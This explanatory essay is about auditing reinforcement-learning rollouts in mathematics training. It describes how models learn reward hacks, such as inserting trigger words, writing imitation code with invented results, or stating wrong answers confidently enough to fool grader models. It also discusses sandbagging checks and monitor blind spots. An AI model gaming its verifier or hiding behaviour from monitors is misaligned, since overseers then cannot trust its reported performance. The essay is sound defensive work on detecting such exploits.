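# Human audits of high-reward rollouts in mathematics reinforcement learning runs

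## How answer checkers reward a model, and what an audit looks for

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes solutions, a program or a second model checks each one, and training makes solutions like the accepted ones more likely. Mathematics suits the method because many problems have a single short answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checking, traces the method's name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Much of the appeal is that no person has to grade the solutions, but this also means that nobody sees them unless someone arranges to look. In a human audit, people read a sample of the rewarded solutions to learn whether the model solved the problems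 or only got past the checker.

### One problem through a training step

One problem in the training runs of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) is 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The training data include the correct answer, 79.637, as the reference answer. The model receives the problem and instructions to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, which is LaTeX markup that software can easily find. A rollout is one complete output for one problem, including the reasoning and the final answer.

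The model writes a group of rollouts for each problem, choosing words with some randomness so that the rollouts differ. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large run with 16 rollouts per problem and 32 problems per step, or 512 rollouts for each update of the model.

The verifier, which can be a program or a model, then checks the rollout and sets its reward. *BV-Blend* (2026) describes the stages for Math-Verify, a common open-source checker. The program extracts a candidate answer from the text, giving priority to a boxed answer. It then cleans up the notation, parses the answer into a symbolic expression, and tests whether that expression equals the reference. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, including when the program cannot parse the answer.

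Small choices in this code change the reward. A reward function in the PyTorch documentation compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed and as plain text if it is not. A rollout that answers 1/2 when the reference answer is 0.5 could therefore earn a reward of 1 on one computer and 0 on another.

Suppose now that 4 of the 16 rollouts reach 79.637. The pass rate, the share of rollouts on one problem that the verifier accepts, is 0.25. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, turns each reward into an advantage: the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes the text of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the text of the others less so. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a pass rate p, an accepted rollout's advantage works out at √((1 − p)/p), which gives these values for a group of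 16:

| Rollouts accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | no rejected rollouts |

The top row matters most for an audit because a lone success on a hard problem is reinforced most strongly, and the formula has no term for whether the success was real. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, so a rollout accepted with a wrong or missing answer or proof (a false positive) is reinforced just as strongly. Some variants of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

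### Three kinds of verifier

Rule-based verifiers, such as Math-Verify, compare answers using hand-written rules, and their errors are mostly rejections of correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular ones in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. The answers they accepted were right more than 99 percent of the time, but on average they missed about 14 percent of the correct answers. For example, a verifier can reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) reworded reference answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four common checkers, which accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of them. The checkers often rejected a correct answer just because it ended in a full stop.

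The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described rule-based checking as resistant to manipulation. This is mostly true, but Xin found an exception. One of the four checkers tolerates a relative error of 0.01 percent, so it accepts any answer that is off by one when the reference answer is 10,000 or more.

A model-based verifier is a language model that reads the reference and the final answer, often with the question too, and returns a verdict. The grading instruction in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is to ignore format mistakes and to count 5.656854249492381 as correct when the reference is 4√2. With this flexibility, a verifier accepts many right answers that rules would reject, but also more wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, one model-based verifier accepted 33.6 percent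 of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of the right ones. A rule-based checker on the same set accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of the right ones. Another model in their survey was stricter, accepting only 2 percent of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2 percent of right ones.

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to how well it resists being fooled during training. Huang and colleagues found that verifiers given extra training in checking answers scored better on such a set but were easier for the model in training to fool. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of the reasoning part of its run because it had seen models exploit them.

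The third kind of checker works on proofs. A formal proof checker such as Lean reads a proof written in a programming language, and its kernel, a small trusted core, confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. The kernel cannot confirm that the formal statement matches the problem someone meant to pose. In Lean's natural numbers 2 − 3 equals 0, so a careless translation can change a theorem unnoticed. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any statement follows from them. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks over five collections of Lean problems and their offshoots and got 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with mechanical proof of a defect. Several collections overlap, so the total is not an error rate. The software around the kernel can also have loopholes.

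Careful work by experts reduces such mistakes but does not eliminate them. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 Lean statements by hand and reviewed each in depth, but a later check by AI models still found formalisation errors in 11 of them.

### Why a reproducible error does more harm than a random one

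A verifier that reverses some of its verdicts at random will reward some wrong rollouts, but nothing in their text predicts which ones, so over thousands of rollouts these rewards push the model in no consistent direction. The expected reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong answer by 1 − f − n, where f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and n is the share of right answers that it rejects. Random errors shrink this gap and slow learning, but the model still learns in the right direction as long as the gap stays above zero.

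Training can tolerate a surprisingly large share of wrong rewards. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Ang Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and their model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent, compared with 75.85 percent with clean rewards. A different model collapsed at 30 percent, so 40 percent is not a safe limit for every model.

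If a feature of the model's output causes the checker to accept wrong answers, rollouts with that feature get higher rewards than others in their group. The update then makes the feature more common in the next batch. An output pattern that reliably produces false positives, so that training can reinforce it, is called an exploit or reward hack.

Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in sums like the one above by using a verifier that accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it before mostly sound arithmetic, and its true accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent. When the word was "python", the model began writing imitation code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under clean training.

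The stall occurs once the verifier accepts nearly everything, because the rollouts in a group then get the same reward and the model has nothing left to learn from (bottom row of the table). In another of these runs, the verifier accepted answers that were only close, and almost every rollout passed by about step 50.

The error rate at the start of training is a poor predictor of the outcome. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that a verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true answer. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but training went worse, apparently because the model learned to aim above or below the true answer.

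Rarity does offer some protection. In the same experiments, rare phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers mostly died out, while rare phrases that accompanied right answers spread as those answers did. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. I see no reason to doubt the direction of that result, but the evidence for it is narrow. The cleanest evidence comes from arithmetic with planted errors, and 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

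### Four things a reader may find

With a 0-or-1 reward, a rewarded rollout is one that the verifier accepted. The reasons for acceptance can vary widely, and so can any repair needed.

The clearest case is a wrong answer that receives a reward of 1, such as 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. This is a false positive, and the verifier is at fault. One instance may be an accident, so the auditor checks whether the verifier rewarded other rollouts for the same reason.

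A right answer at the end of bad reasoning is harder to see. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators study the output of a small model trained on final answers alone, and sorted the flawed solutions into six types. In one type, an invalid derivation happens to give the right result, as when cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4. In the "miracle steps" of the title, a muddled solution suddenly states the right value with no derivation. The model may partly be recalling these answers from memory. When it had to answer without reasoning, its top 64 candidates included the right answer for 83 percent of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63 percent for the other types.

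Correct answers with flawed reasoning are common on hard problems. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models trained on outcomes produced 80.1 percent correct answers but only 39.7 percent correct reasoning, by human evaluation. Mang and colleagues call these rollouts false positives. But a verifier that compares only final answers has made no mistake on them, and a better comparison would not catch them, so an audit should count them separately from verifier errors.

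Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem about x² + y² − 1 = 4xy whose published solution has two variables swapped. A verifier that uses such a reference rewards the error and rejects the correct derivation, and only someone who works through the mathematics will notice. The error should be fixed in the dataset. Gupta and Joshi report that training on wrong references modelled on a model's own mistakes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when these references made up a tenth of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it.

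Some rollouts look strange but deserve their reward. The first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained by reinforcement learning alone, mixed English and Chinese within one solution and broke off an algebra problem with "Wait, wait. Wait." before starting over. Strange output can still reveal a fault in the verifier. When Egashira and colleagues made a verifier reject every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. Its correct answers deserved their reward, but it had switched languages because the verifier rejected correct answers in English.

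### What the average reward hides, and what an audit adds

All four kinds of rollout can be logged with the same reward, 1. If a is the share of rollouts with a right answer, and n and f are the verifier's two error rates as before, the average reward is a(1 − n) + (1 − a)f. This formula has no term for whether the reasoning is sound, and the average alone cannot determine a, n and f. An average of 0.60 fits a model that is right 60 percent of the time under a perfect verifier. It fits about as well a model that is right 70 percent of the time under a verifier that misses 14 percent of right answers, or one that is right half the time under a verifier that accepts a fifth of the wrong ones.

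*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run that trained a model to write verified programs, and concludes that a rising reward curve measures optimisation of the verifier pipeline and not necessarily progress on the tasks.

One remedy is automated monitoring, in which software computes values for every rollout or step and flags any that look wrong. These values might include the output's length, the pass rate, or the verdict of an oracle grader (a stronger or independent grader that checks the verifier and is not used to set rewards). Monitoring covers the whole run with little effort, but it tests only for what someone thought to measure, and a model used as a monitor may miss the same errors as the verifier. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of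 each of 720 correct solutions and left the final answer alone. Three model judges told to assess the reasoning accepted 93, 98 and 92 percent of the damaged solutions, compared with 93, 98 and 90 percent of the originals.

In an audit, people read sampled rollouts according to a plan, either to find exploits or to put an upper bound on how common they are. Readers can recognise tricks that no metric was built to catch, but they miss things. The 11 faulty Lean statements, for example, survived expert review. Readers are also slow, and the first DeepSeek-R1 model trained on about 5.3 million rollouts (10,400 steps of 512), many of them thousands of words long.

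## Sampling by reward: how many rollouts must be read

An auditor can find an exploit by reading a small fraction of a run's 5.3 million rollouts. With a sample this small, the chance of finding the exploit depends on how common it is, how well readers recognise it and how many rollouts they read, and hardly at all on the length of the run. Choosing well where to sample can cut the number of rollouts they need to read from hundreds to a handful.

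### The detection formula

Prevalence, p, is the share of rollouts in a stated group that contain the exploit. Reviewer sensitivity, s, is the probability that a reader who sees the exploit recognises it. A reader who checks one rollout drawn at random from the group therefore finds the exploit with probability ps and does not find it with probability 1 − ps.

If the auditor draws n rollouts independently, all n readings turn up nothing with probability (1 − ps)^n. The detection probability, the chance that the audit finds at least one exploit, is therefore

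1 − (1 − ps)^n

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ps), rounded up:

| Prevalence | Readings for 95% detection, s = 1 | Readings for 95% detection, s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 |
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 42,795 |

For a rare exploit, a 95 percent chance of detection requires reading about 3/(ps) rollouts, where p is the exploit's prevalence and s is the chance that a reader recognizes it. An exploit that is ten times rarer therefore takes ten times as much reading. Raising the chance of detection adds less. At a prevalence of 1 percent, readers who recognize every instance need 69 rollouts for a 50 percent chance of detection, 299 for 95 percent and 459 for 99 percent.

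Veterinarians use the same calculation to decide how many animals to test. The *Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures* for foot-and-mouth disease includes test sensitivity in the probability of detection per sample, then solves for n as above. It uses the term "design prevalence" for the prevalence that a survey must be able to detect. An auditor also needs to choose a design prevalence, because nobody knows the true p in advance. The choice depends on how much damage an exploit could do before the next audit. Training reinforces exploits, so one that is too rare to find at an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) may be easy to find at a later one.

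Readers tend to miss the same kinds of exploit repeatedly, so their readings are not the independent chances that the formula assumes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, shows this pattern in an automated monitor. Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, and that part flagged about 90 percent of them often enough to count as severe issues. The misses fell into particular types, such as the model stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepts it.

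Suppose a reader has a 70 percent chance of being able to recognize a certain trick, and otherwise never notices it. After 427 readings at a prevalence of 1 percent, the detection probability is 69 percent instead of 95, and further reading cannot raise it above 70. If a second reader with unrelated blind spots reads the same rollouts, the probability rises to about 90 percent. An auditor can estimate s by planting known exploits among the rollouts, but the estimate holds only for exploits like the planted ones.

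### When the audit finds nothing

If n readings turn up no exploit, the 95 percent upper limit on prevalence is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 300 readings, the limit is about 1 percent. The rule assumes that readers miss no exploits. At prevalence p, the probability of n clean readings is then (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

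Imperfect readers raise the limit to 3/(ns), or 1.4 percent for 300 readings at s = 0.7. The approximation is good for samples above about 30. For 30 readings by perfect readers, it gives 10 percent, and the exact calculation gives 9.5 percent.

Medical researchers use the rule when a drug trial records no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial checked for side effects, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. The same caution applies to audits, since a report of "no exploits in 300 rollouts" means little without an estimate of s.

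Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar zero result on a different subject. To check whether the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) on tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic drew 1,000 test transcripts at random and had another model grade each one for warning signs. A researcher reviewed the grader's responses wherever its scores passed a low threshold and found no explicit sandbagging.

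By the rule of three, the upper limit is 0.3 percent if this process would have caught every case, and 0.6 percent if it would have caught half. The limit applies to the mixture that Anthropic sampled, which included two partly trained versions of the model and one without the usual safeguards. If 250 of the transcripts came from the final version, the limit for that version alone would be 1.2 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that such a check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentions. If it would miss nearly all such cases, s is close to zero and the sample gives almost no limit.

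A 95 percent limit is also different from a 95 percent chance that the run is clean. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* distinguishes methods that aim for a given chance of detection from those that aim for a given probability that disease is absent. The second kind needs a starting estimate. If an auditor begins by thinking it equally likely that the run has an exploit at 1 percent prevalence or has none, 299 clean readings by readers who never miss an exploit lower the probability of an exploit to just below 5 percent. An auditor who started at 90 percent, perhaps because the verifier was new and untested, should still put the probability at 31 percent after those readings, and would need 512 clean readings in total to reach 5 percent.

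Complete certainty is unattainable in either case. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that it would require applying a perfect test to every member of the population.

### When the audit finds something

One confirmed exploit is enough to show that the verifier has a flaw. To judge how much of the training signal is affected, the auditor needs a range for the prevalence of exploits, such as the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval. If readers find k exploits in n rollouts, the lower end of the 95 percent interval is the prevalence at which finding k or more has a 2.5 percent probability. The upper end is the prevalence at which finding k or fewer has the same probability.

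For 3 exploits in 300 rollouts, the interval runs from 0.2 to 2.9 percent. For 1 in 300, it runs from 0.008 to 1.8 percent, so the upper end is more than 200 times the lower end. If s is 0.7, dividing both ends of the interval for 3 in 300 by 0.7 corrects for the exploits that readers missed and gives 0.3 to 4.1 percent. These calculations assume that readers finish the planned sample. If they stop at the first exploit, the observed share will tend to overstate the prevalence.

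Many published evaluations use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for test scores, with a standard error of √(x(1 − x)/n), where x is the share of successes in n trials. It works well for a score of 65 percent on 5,000 questions. For 3 exploits in 300 rollouts, the interval starts at −0.1 percent, which is impossible. If the audit finds no exploits, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the run certainly contains none.

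*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against CLT-based intervals for samples smaller than a few hundred. These intervals are especially unsuitable for audits because the counts are close to zero. Miller's advice is meant for large evaluations, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

### Drawing from the rewarded rollouts

Every successful exploit earns a reward, so auditors looking for exploits don't need to read rejected rollouts. If an exploit appears in 0.5 percent of all rollouts and the verifier accepts 40 percent, it appears in 0.5/40, or 1.25 percent, of the rewarded ones. Readers who recognize the exploit whenever they see it would need to read 598 rollouts sampled from the whole run to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one example, but only 239 sampled from the rewarded rollouts.

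Sampling only rewarded rollouts divides the exploit's prevalence by the pass rate. At a pass rate of 5 percent, the same exploit would make up 10 percent of the rewarded rollouts, and the auditor would need to read 29 of them. At a pass rate of 90 percent, it would make up 0.56 percent, and the auditor would need to read 538. The advantage of sampling by reward therefore shrinks as training raises the pass rate.

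### Looking where honest success is rare

The same reasoning applies within the rewarded rollouts. Exploits are easier to find on very hard problems, where there are few honest solutions, than on easy problems, where honest solutions far outnumber exploits.

Suppose that the exploit in the example occurs only in the hardest tenth of the problems. To make up 0.5 percent of all rollouts, it must appear in 5 percent of the rollouts on those problems. If the model honestly solves these problems 2 percent of the time, the verifier accepts 7 percent of the rollouts, and 5 of every 7 accepted rollouts, or about 71 percent, are exploits. A reader who recognizes every exploit then has a 98 percent chance of finding at least one in three accepted rollouts. If the reader recognizes only 70 percent of exploits (s = 0.7), the chance is 88 percent with three rollouts and 97 percent with five.

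An auditor who samples from all rewarded rollouts must read 239 of them because few come from the hardest tenth of problems, the only ones where this exploit occurs. That tenth supplies 0.7 of every 40 rewarded rollouts, or 1.75 percent, so a sample of 239 contains about four from it.

Exploits also do much of their damage on hard problems. If every hard problem has the same 5 percent exploit rate, 56 percent of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one exploit. Often, at most one other rollout in the group will be accepted, and GRPO reinforces accepted rollouts most strongly when they are rare in their group.

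Stratifying a sample means dividing the population into groups, or strata, and drawing a set number from each. To stratify by difficulty, the auditor should fix each problem's difficulty before training begins, for example from the starting model's pass rate. The current pass rate is a poor guide because the exploit raises it. In the example it has already risen from 2 to 7 percent, and if the exploit spreads to most rollouts, the hardest problems will look easy in the verifier's records.

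An audit that concentrates on hard problems assumes that the exploit is more common there. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* covers both representative sampling and risk-based sampling, which favours the animals most likely to be infected. An audit can combine the two approaches by dividing the difficulty scale into ten equal bands and reading 30 rewarded rollouts from each, 300 in all. This gives about a 95 percent chance of catching any exploit that appears in a tenth of the rewarded rollouts in at least one band.

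Equal shares, however, make an exploit on easy problems harder to find. Suppose the exploit is instead in the easiest tenth of problems, again in 5 percent of the rollouts there, and the verifier accepts 95 percent of all rollouts on those problems. The 30 readings from that stratum would have an 80 percent chance of finding the exploit, compared with 98 percent for 300 readings drawn from all rewarded rollouts. I would still accept that loss, since a plain random sample includes very few rollouts from the problems where rewards are most suspect, but reading none from easy problems would be a mistake.

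### Turning a stratified sample into a prevalence

A sample that favours hard problems exaggerates how common an exploit is across the run. Suppose an auditor reads 30 rewarded rollouts from the hardest tenth of problems and 270 drawn at random from the rest, and finds 21 exploits, all among the 30. The raw share is 21/300, or 7 percent, but the true prevalence in this example is 1.25 percent.

To correct for this, the auditor multiplies the share found in each stratum by that stratum's share of all rewarded rollouts and adds the results:

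estimated prevalence = W₁(k₁/n₁) + W₂(k₂/n₂) + …

Here W is the stratum's share of the rewarded rollouts, k is the number of exploits found in it and n is the number of rollouts read. The hardest tenth has a weight of 0.0175, so the estimate is 0.0175 × 0.70 + 0.9825 × 0, or 1.2 percent of rewarded rollouts. Using the stratum's share of the problems, 0.10, as the weight would again give the wrong answer, 7 percent. The overall pass rate is 40 percent, so the estimate is about 0.5 percent of all rollouts.

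Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the stratum with no findings. By the rule of three, the prevalence there could be as high as 3/270, or 1.1 percent, which would almost double the total. The exact binomial interval applies to each stratum separately, not to the pooled count of 21 in 300.

### Why 16 rollouts of one problem are not 16 observations

An auditor who has just worked through a problem may want to read all the rollouts the model wrote for it. This saves effort, but the verifier checks them all against the same reference answer, which it parses the same way each time. If a parsing fault makes it accept any answer to the problem, all 16 rollouts in the group may be false positives, whereas a problem without a fault may produce none.

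The design effect measures how much information is lost because rollouts of the same problem resemble each other. *GYROval* (2026), which presents a test of cultural values in language models, gives the formula that the statistician Kish developed for surveys, 1 + ρ(m − 1). Here m is the average number of rollouts read per problem, and ρ measures how similar rollouts of the same problem are, from 0 (no more similar than any other rollouts) to 1 (identical in the feature being audited). Dividing the number of rollouts read by the design effect gives the number of independent rollouts that would be equally informative. With m = 16 and ρ = 1, the design effect is 16, so the 16 rollouts of a problem count as one observation.

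In practice ρ usually lies in between. In one of Miller's worked examples, the chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes ρ 1/3. Sixteen answers to one question then give less information than three answers to different questions. Miller also measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. Accounting for the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the design effect, which is the square of that ratio, was about 9.3. If rewarded rollouts were equally alike, reading 300 of them in full groups would give about as much information as reading 32 independent ones.

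Reading many rollouts from a few problems also makes faults harder to detect. Suppose a fault affects 1 percent of problems and every rewarded rollout on them. Reading 16 rollouts from each of 19 problems, 304 in all, has a 17 percent chance of finding it. Reading one rollout from each of 304 problems raises the chance to 95 percent.

Statistical corrections can widen an interval to allow for grouping, but they are reliable only with many groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50, below which the usual correction tends to give intervals that are too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* prefers a Bayesian model that represents the groups directly. For an audit, it is easier to read one rollout per problem and open the rest of the group only if that rollout looks suspicious.

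If the auditor picks problems at random and then reads one rewarded rollout from each, a problem with one rewarded rollout is as likely to be selected as a problem with 16. This oversamples rollouts from hard problems, which helps detection, but to estimate prevalence the auditor must weight each rollout by the number of rewarded rollouts on its problem.

### Why some unrewarded rollouts belong in the sample

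A failed exploit earns no reward, so a sample of rewarded rollouts will never contain one. It can still be an early warning, because a model that keeps trying variations may eventually find one that works. When Anthropic tested its training monitor, one of the hacks it missed was an attempt to use a tool in an unsupported way. The monitor classed this as "wasted / inefficient tool usage", although it would have been a reward hack if it had succeeded.

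Rejected rollouts also show how often the verifier rejects correct answers. Suppose a model is right half the time, and its verifier accepts no wrong answers but rejects 14 percent of correct ones, the average Huang and colleagues found for rule-based verifiers. About 12 percent of the rejected rollouts are then correct, so a sample of 60 should contain about seven correct rollouts.

A third use is comparing rewarded and rejected rollouts on the same problems. An odd phrase that appears in 10 percent of both groups probably isn't what gets answers accepted, but one that appears in 10 percent of one group and almost none of the other is worth testing. Reading about 60 unrewarded rollouts gives the auditor a 95 percent chance of seeing any given pattern that occurs in 5 percent of them.

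### A real fault that 100 samples could have caught

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* discloses that a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's private reasoning in about 8 percent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic tries to prevent this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Although this was a fault in the training setup rather than an exploit that a model found in mathematics problems, the number of rollouts that must be read to find it is calculated in the same way.

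Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the accidental training against the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning. With p = 0.08 and a perfect inspector, the formula gives a detection probability of 1 − 0.92^100, or 99.98 percent.

Redwood Research adds that someone must have told the inspector that the reward code should not see the reasoning. Without that instruction, an inspector could see the fault and think it normal. At s = 0.5 the detection probability is still 98 percent, but at s = 0.1 it falls to 55 percent. Redwood Research also proposes inspecting the exact input to the reward code, because the fault would not be visible in the rollout itself.

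The sample would also have to cover the whole run. Anthropic traced the error to three areas of training: computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. A random sample of 100 episodes from the full mixture would be likely to find an error clustered in this way, but ten episodes from each of ten environments could easily miss it. If all environments were equally large and 8 percent of them had the error in every episode, sampling ten environments would find it only 57 percent of the time.

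An earlier error in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 was much rarer. According to Anthropic, it exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 percent of episodes, mostly late in training, and always when a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. At 0.01 percent, 100 random samples have about a 1 percent chance of including such an episode. Redwood Research agrees that an audit would have had more trouble catching this error, and suggests focusing some of the inspection on especially influential parts of training, such as the end.

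Stratifying by type of request could help even more. If one type made up 0.1 percent of all episodes, a fault confined to it that affected 0.01 percent of episodes overall would appear in a tenth of that group, and reading 29 episodes from the group would probably find it. But the auditor would have to choose the group without knowing about the fault. Redwood Research also describes an automated check that changes only the reasoning in randomly chosen episodes and tests whether the reward changes. If the fault affects 0.01 percent of episodes, this check would still need about 30,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of detection, but no one would have to read them.

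## Sampling by jumps in pass rate and by unfamiliar answers

Sampling by difficulty relies on what an auditor knows before training starts. During a run, a new exploit can show up in the logs as passes on problems the model used to fail, and as accepted answers that look unlike anything it wrote earlier. Auditors can use either sign to find rollouts that are more likely than average to contain a new exploit. Published reports on mathematics runs describe very little use of either, so most of what follows combines arithmetic with evidence from related fields.

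### Flagging improbable rises

For each problem, the auditor records how many rollouts the verifier accepted each time the problem came up. Software flags the problem for human review when the latest count is too high to be explained by chance.

The pass rate that should count as suspiciously high depends on the number of problems. Suppose a run has 10,000 problems, each with a true pass rate of 5 percent, and the model writes 16 rollouts for each. The probability of exactly k successes on one problem is C(16, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(16 − k), where C(16, k) is the number of ways to choose k rollouts from 16. Summing this from k = 4 to 16 gives a 0.7 percent probability of four or more successes. Among 10,000 problems, about 70 will have four or more successes by chance, and about one will have six or more.

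| Successes needed for a flag | Problems flagged by chance | Chance of a flag if the true rate is now 30% | Chance of a flag if it is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 16 | 70 | 75% | 99% |
| 5 of 16 | 8.6 | 55% | 96% |
| 6 of 16 | 0.8 | 34% | 89% |
| 7 of 16 | 0.06 | 18% | 77% |

With a threshold of four successes, readers could spend most of their time on problems flagged by chance. With a threshold of six, they would see about one false flag in each pass through the problems, but they would miss two thirds of the problems whose pass rate had risen to 30 percent. Combining two visits to each problem, with a threshold of eight successes in 32 rollouts, catches 79 percent of those problems and gives 1.4 false flags.

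Real problems have different pass rates, and nobody knows their true values. The starting model failed all eight attempts on 823 of the 5,584 training problems in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026). Eight failures in eight attempts are compatible with a true pass rate as high as 31 percent, at the usual 95 percent limit.

The auditor can instead compare the earlier and later counts with Fisher's exact test. If a problem goes from 0 of 16 to 6 of 16 and its pass rate did not change, the probability that all six successes fall in the later visit is C(16, 6)/C(32, 6), or 0.9 percent. With 10,000 problems to check, that is weak evidence of a change. If the earlier record is 0 of 64, the probability falls to 0.003 percent.

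An auditor can also measure chance variation. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), a study of training on the model's own majority answer, collected 64 answers to each of 134 hard competition problems and counted how often the majority answer changed during training. As a baseline, it counted how often the majority differed between two halves of the answers from the same checkpoint. An auditor can compare pass rates between two halves in the same way, without assuming anything about the true pass rates.

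A bigger difficulty is that each problem may come up too rarely to reveal a jump in time. At 32 problems per step, as in the large DeepSeek-R1 run, it takes 313 steps to go through 10,000 problems once, and an exploit can take over sooner than that. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems against several language-model judges, and 12 of their 36 main runs developed an exploit within 300 steps. Every 10 steps, they had the model answer the same 100 test problems twice each. They counted an exploit as under way once its share of the 200 outputs was at least five percentage points above its starting level at two consecutive tests. I think a small, fixed test set like this is a better basis for a jump alarm than the histories of the training problems, which can supplement it.

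### Honest learning also jumps

A model that learns a new technique starts solving problems it used to fail, sometimes abruptly. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives this pattern mathematically for training on a mixture of short and much longer tasks. Rewards on the longer tasks stay near zero for a long time, because the few successes are lucky guesses that teach the model nothing, and then climb quickly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports the same pattern in experiments on programming tasks.

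*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed math problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, and some of those later became unsolvable again. So an auditor can't treat a rise in pass rate as suspicious just because it was sudden or didn't last.

Other rises in pass rate come from the model more reliably using knowledge it already had. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) looked at physics problems that the starting model solved in one to four of eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. A reader searched the starting model's samples for a step in the solution and found it stated in wrong attempts on all 26 problems. On 17 problems, those attempts didn't carry the step through, and on the other 9, they used it correctly but went wrong elsewhere.

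Pass rates can even rise broadly while the accuracy of the model's most probable answers barely changes. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. After 50 steps, one model's accuracy on randomly sampled answers had risen by 23 points, while the accuracy of its single most probable answers had risen by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error. The model had mostly become more consistent. Training with a correct reward produced the same early rise, so widespread rises in pass rate during the first 50 or so steps are weak evidence of an exploit.

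*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no statistic computed from the full record of problems, rollouts and verdicts can show whether the verifier accepts wrong answers. The proof compares two cases with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is right and one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so training runs the same way and any alarm based on the record goes off equally often. The proof assumes that the verdicts are the only information about correctness. Someone has to read the flagged rollouts because a person can also judge the answers directly, for example by seeing that a lone bracket was accepted as the sum of three numbers.

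### Which rises to read first

Auditors should first check cases where pass rates rise on many unrelated problems at the same checkpoint. A newly learned technique helps on the problems where it applies, so if pass rates in geometry, probability and number theory all rise together, the cause is probably not mathematical. Luck is also unlikely, because with a threshold of six successes, the chance of five or more false flags in one pass through the example's 10,000 problems is about 0.15 percent.

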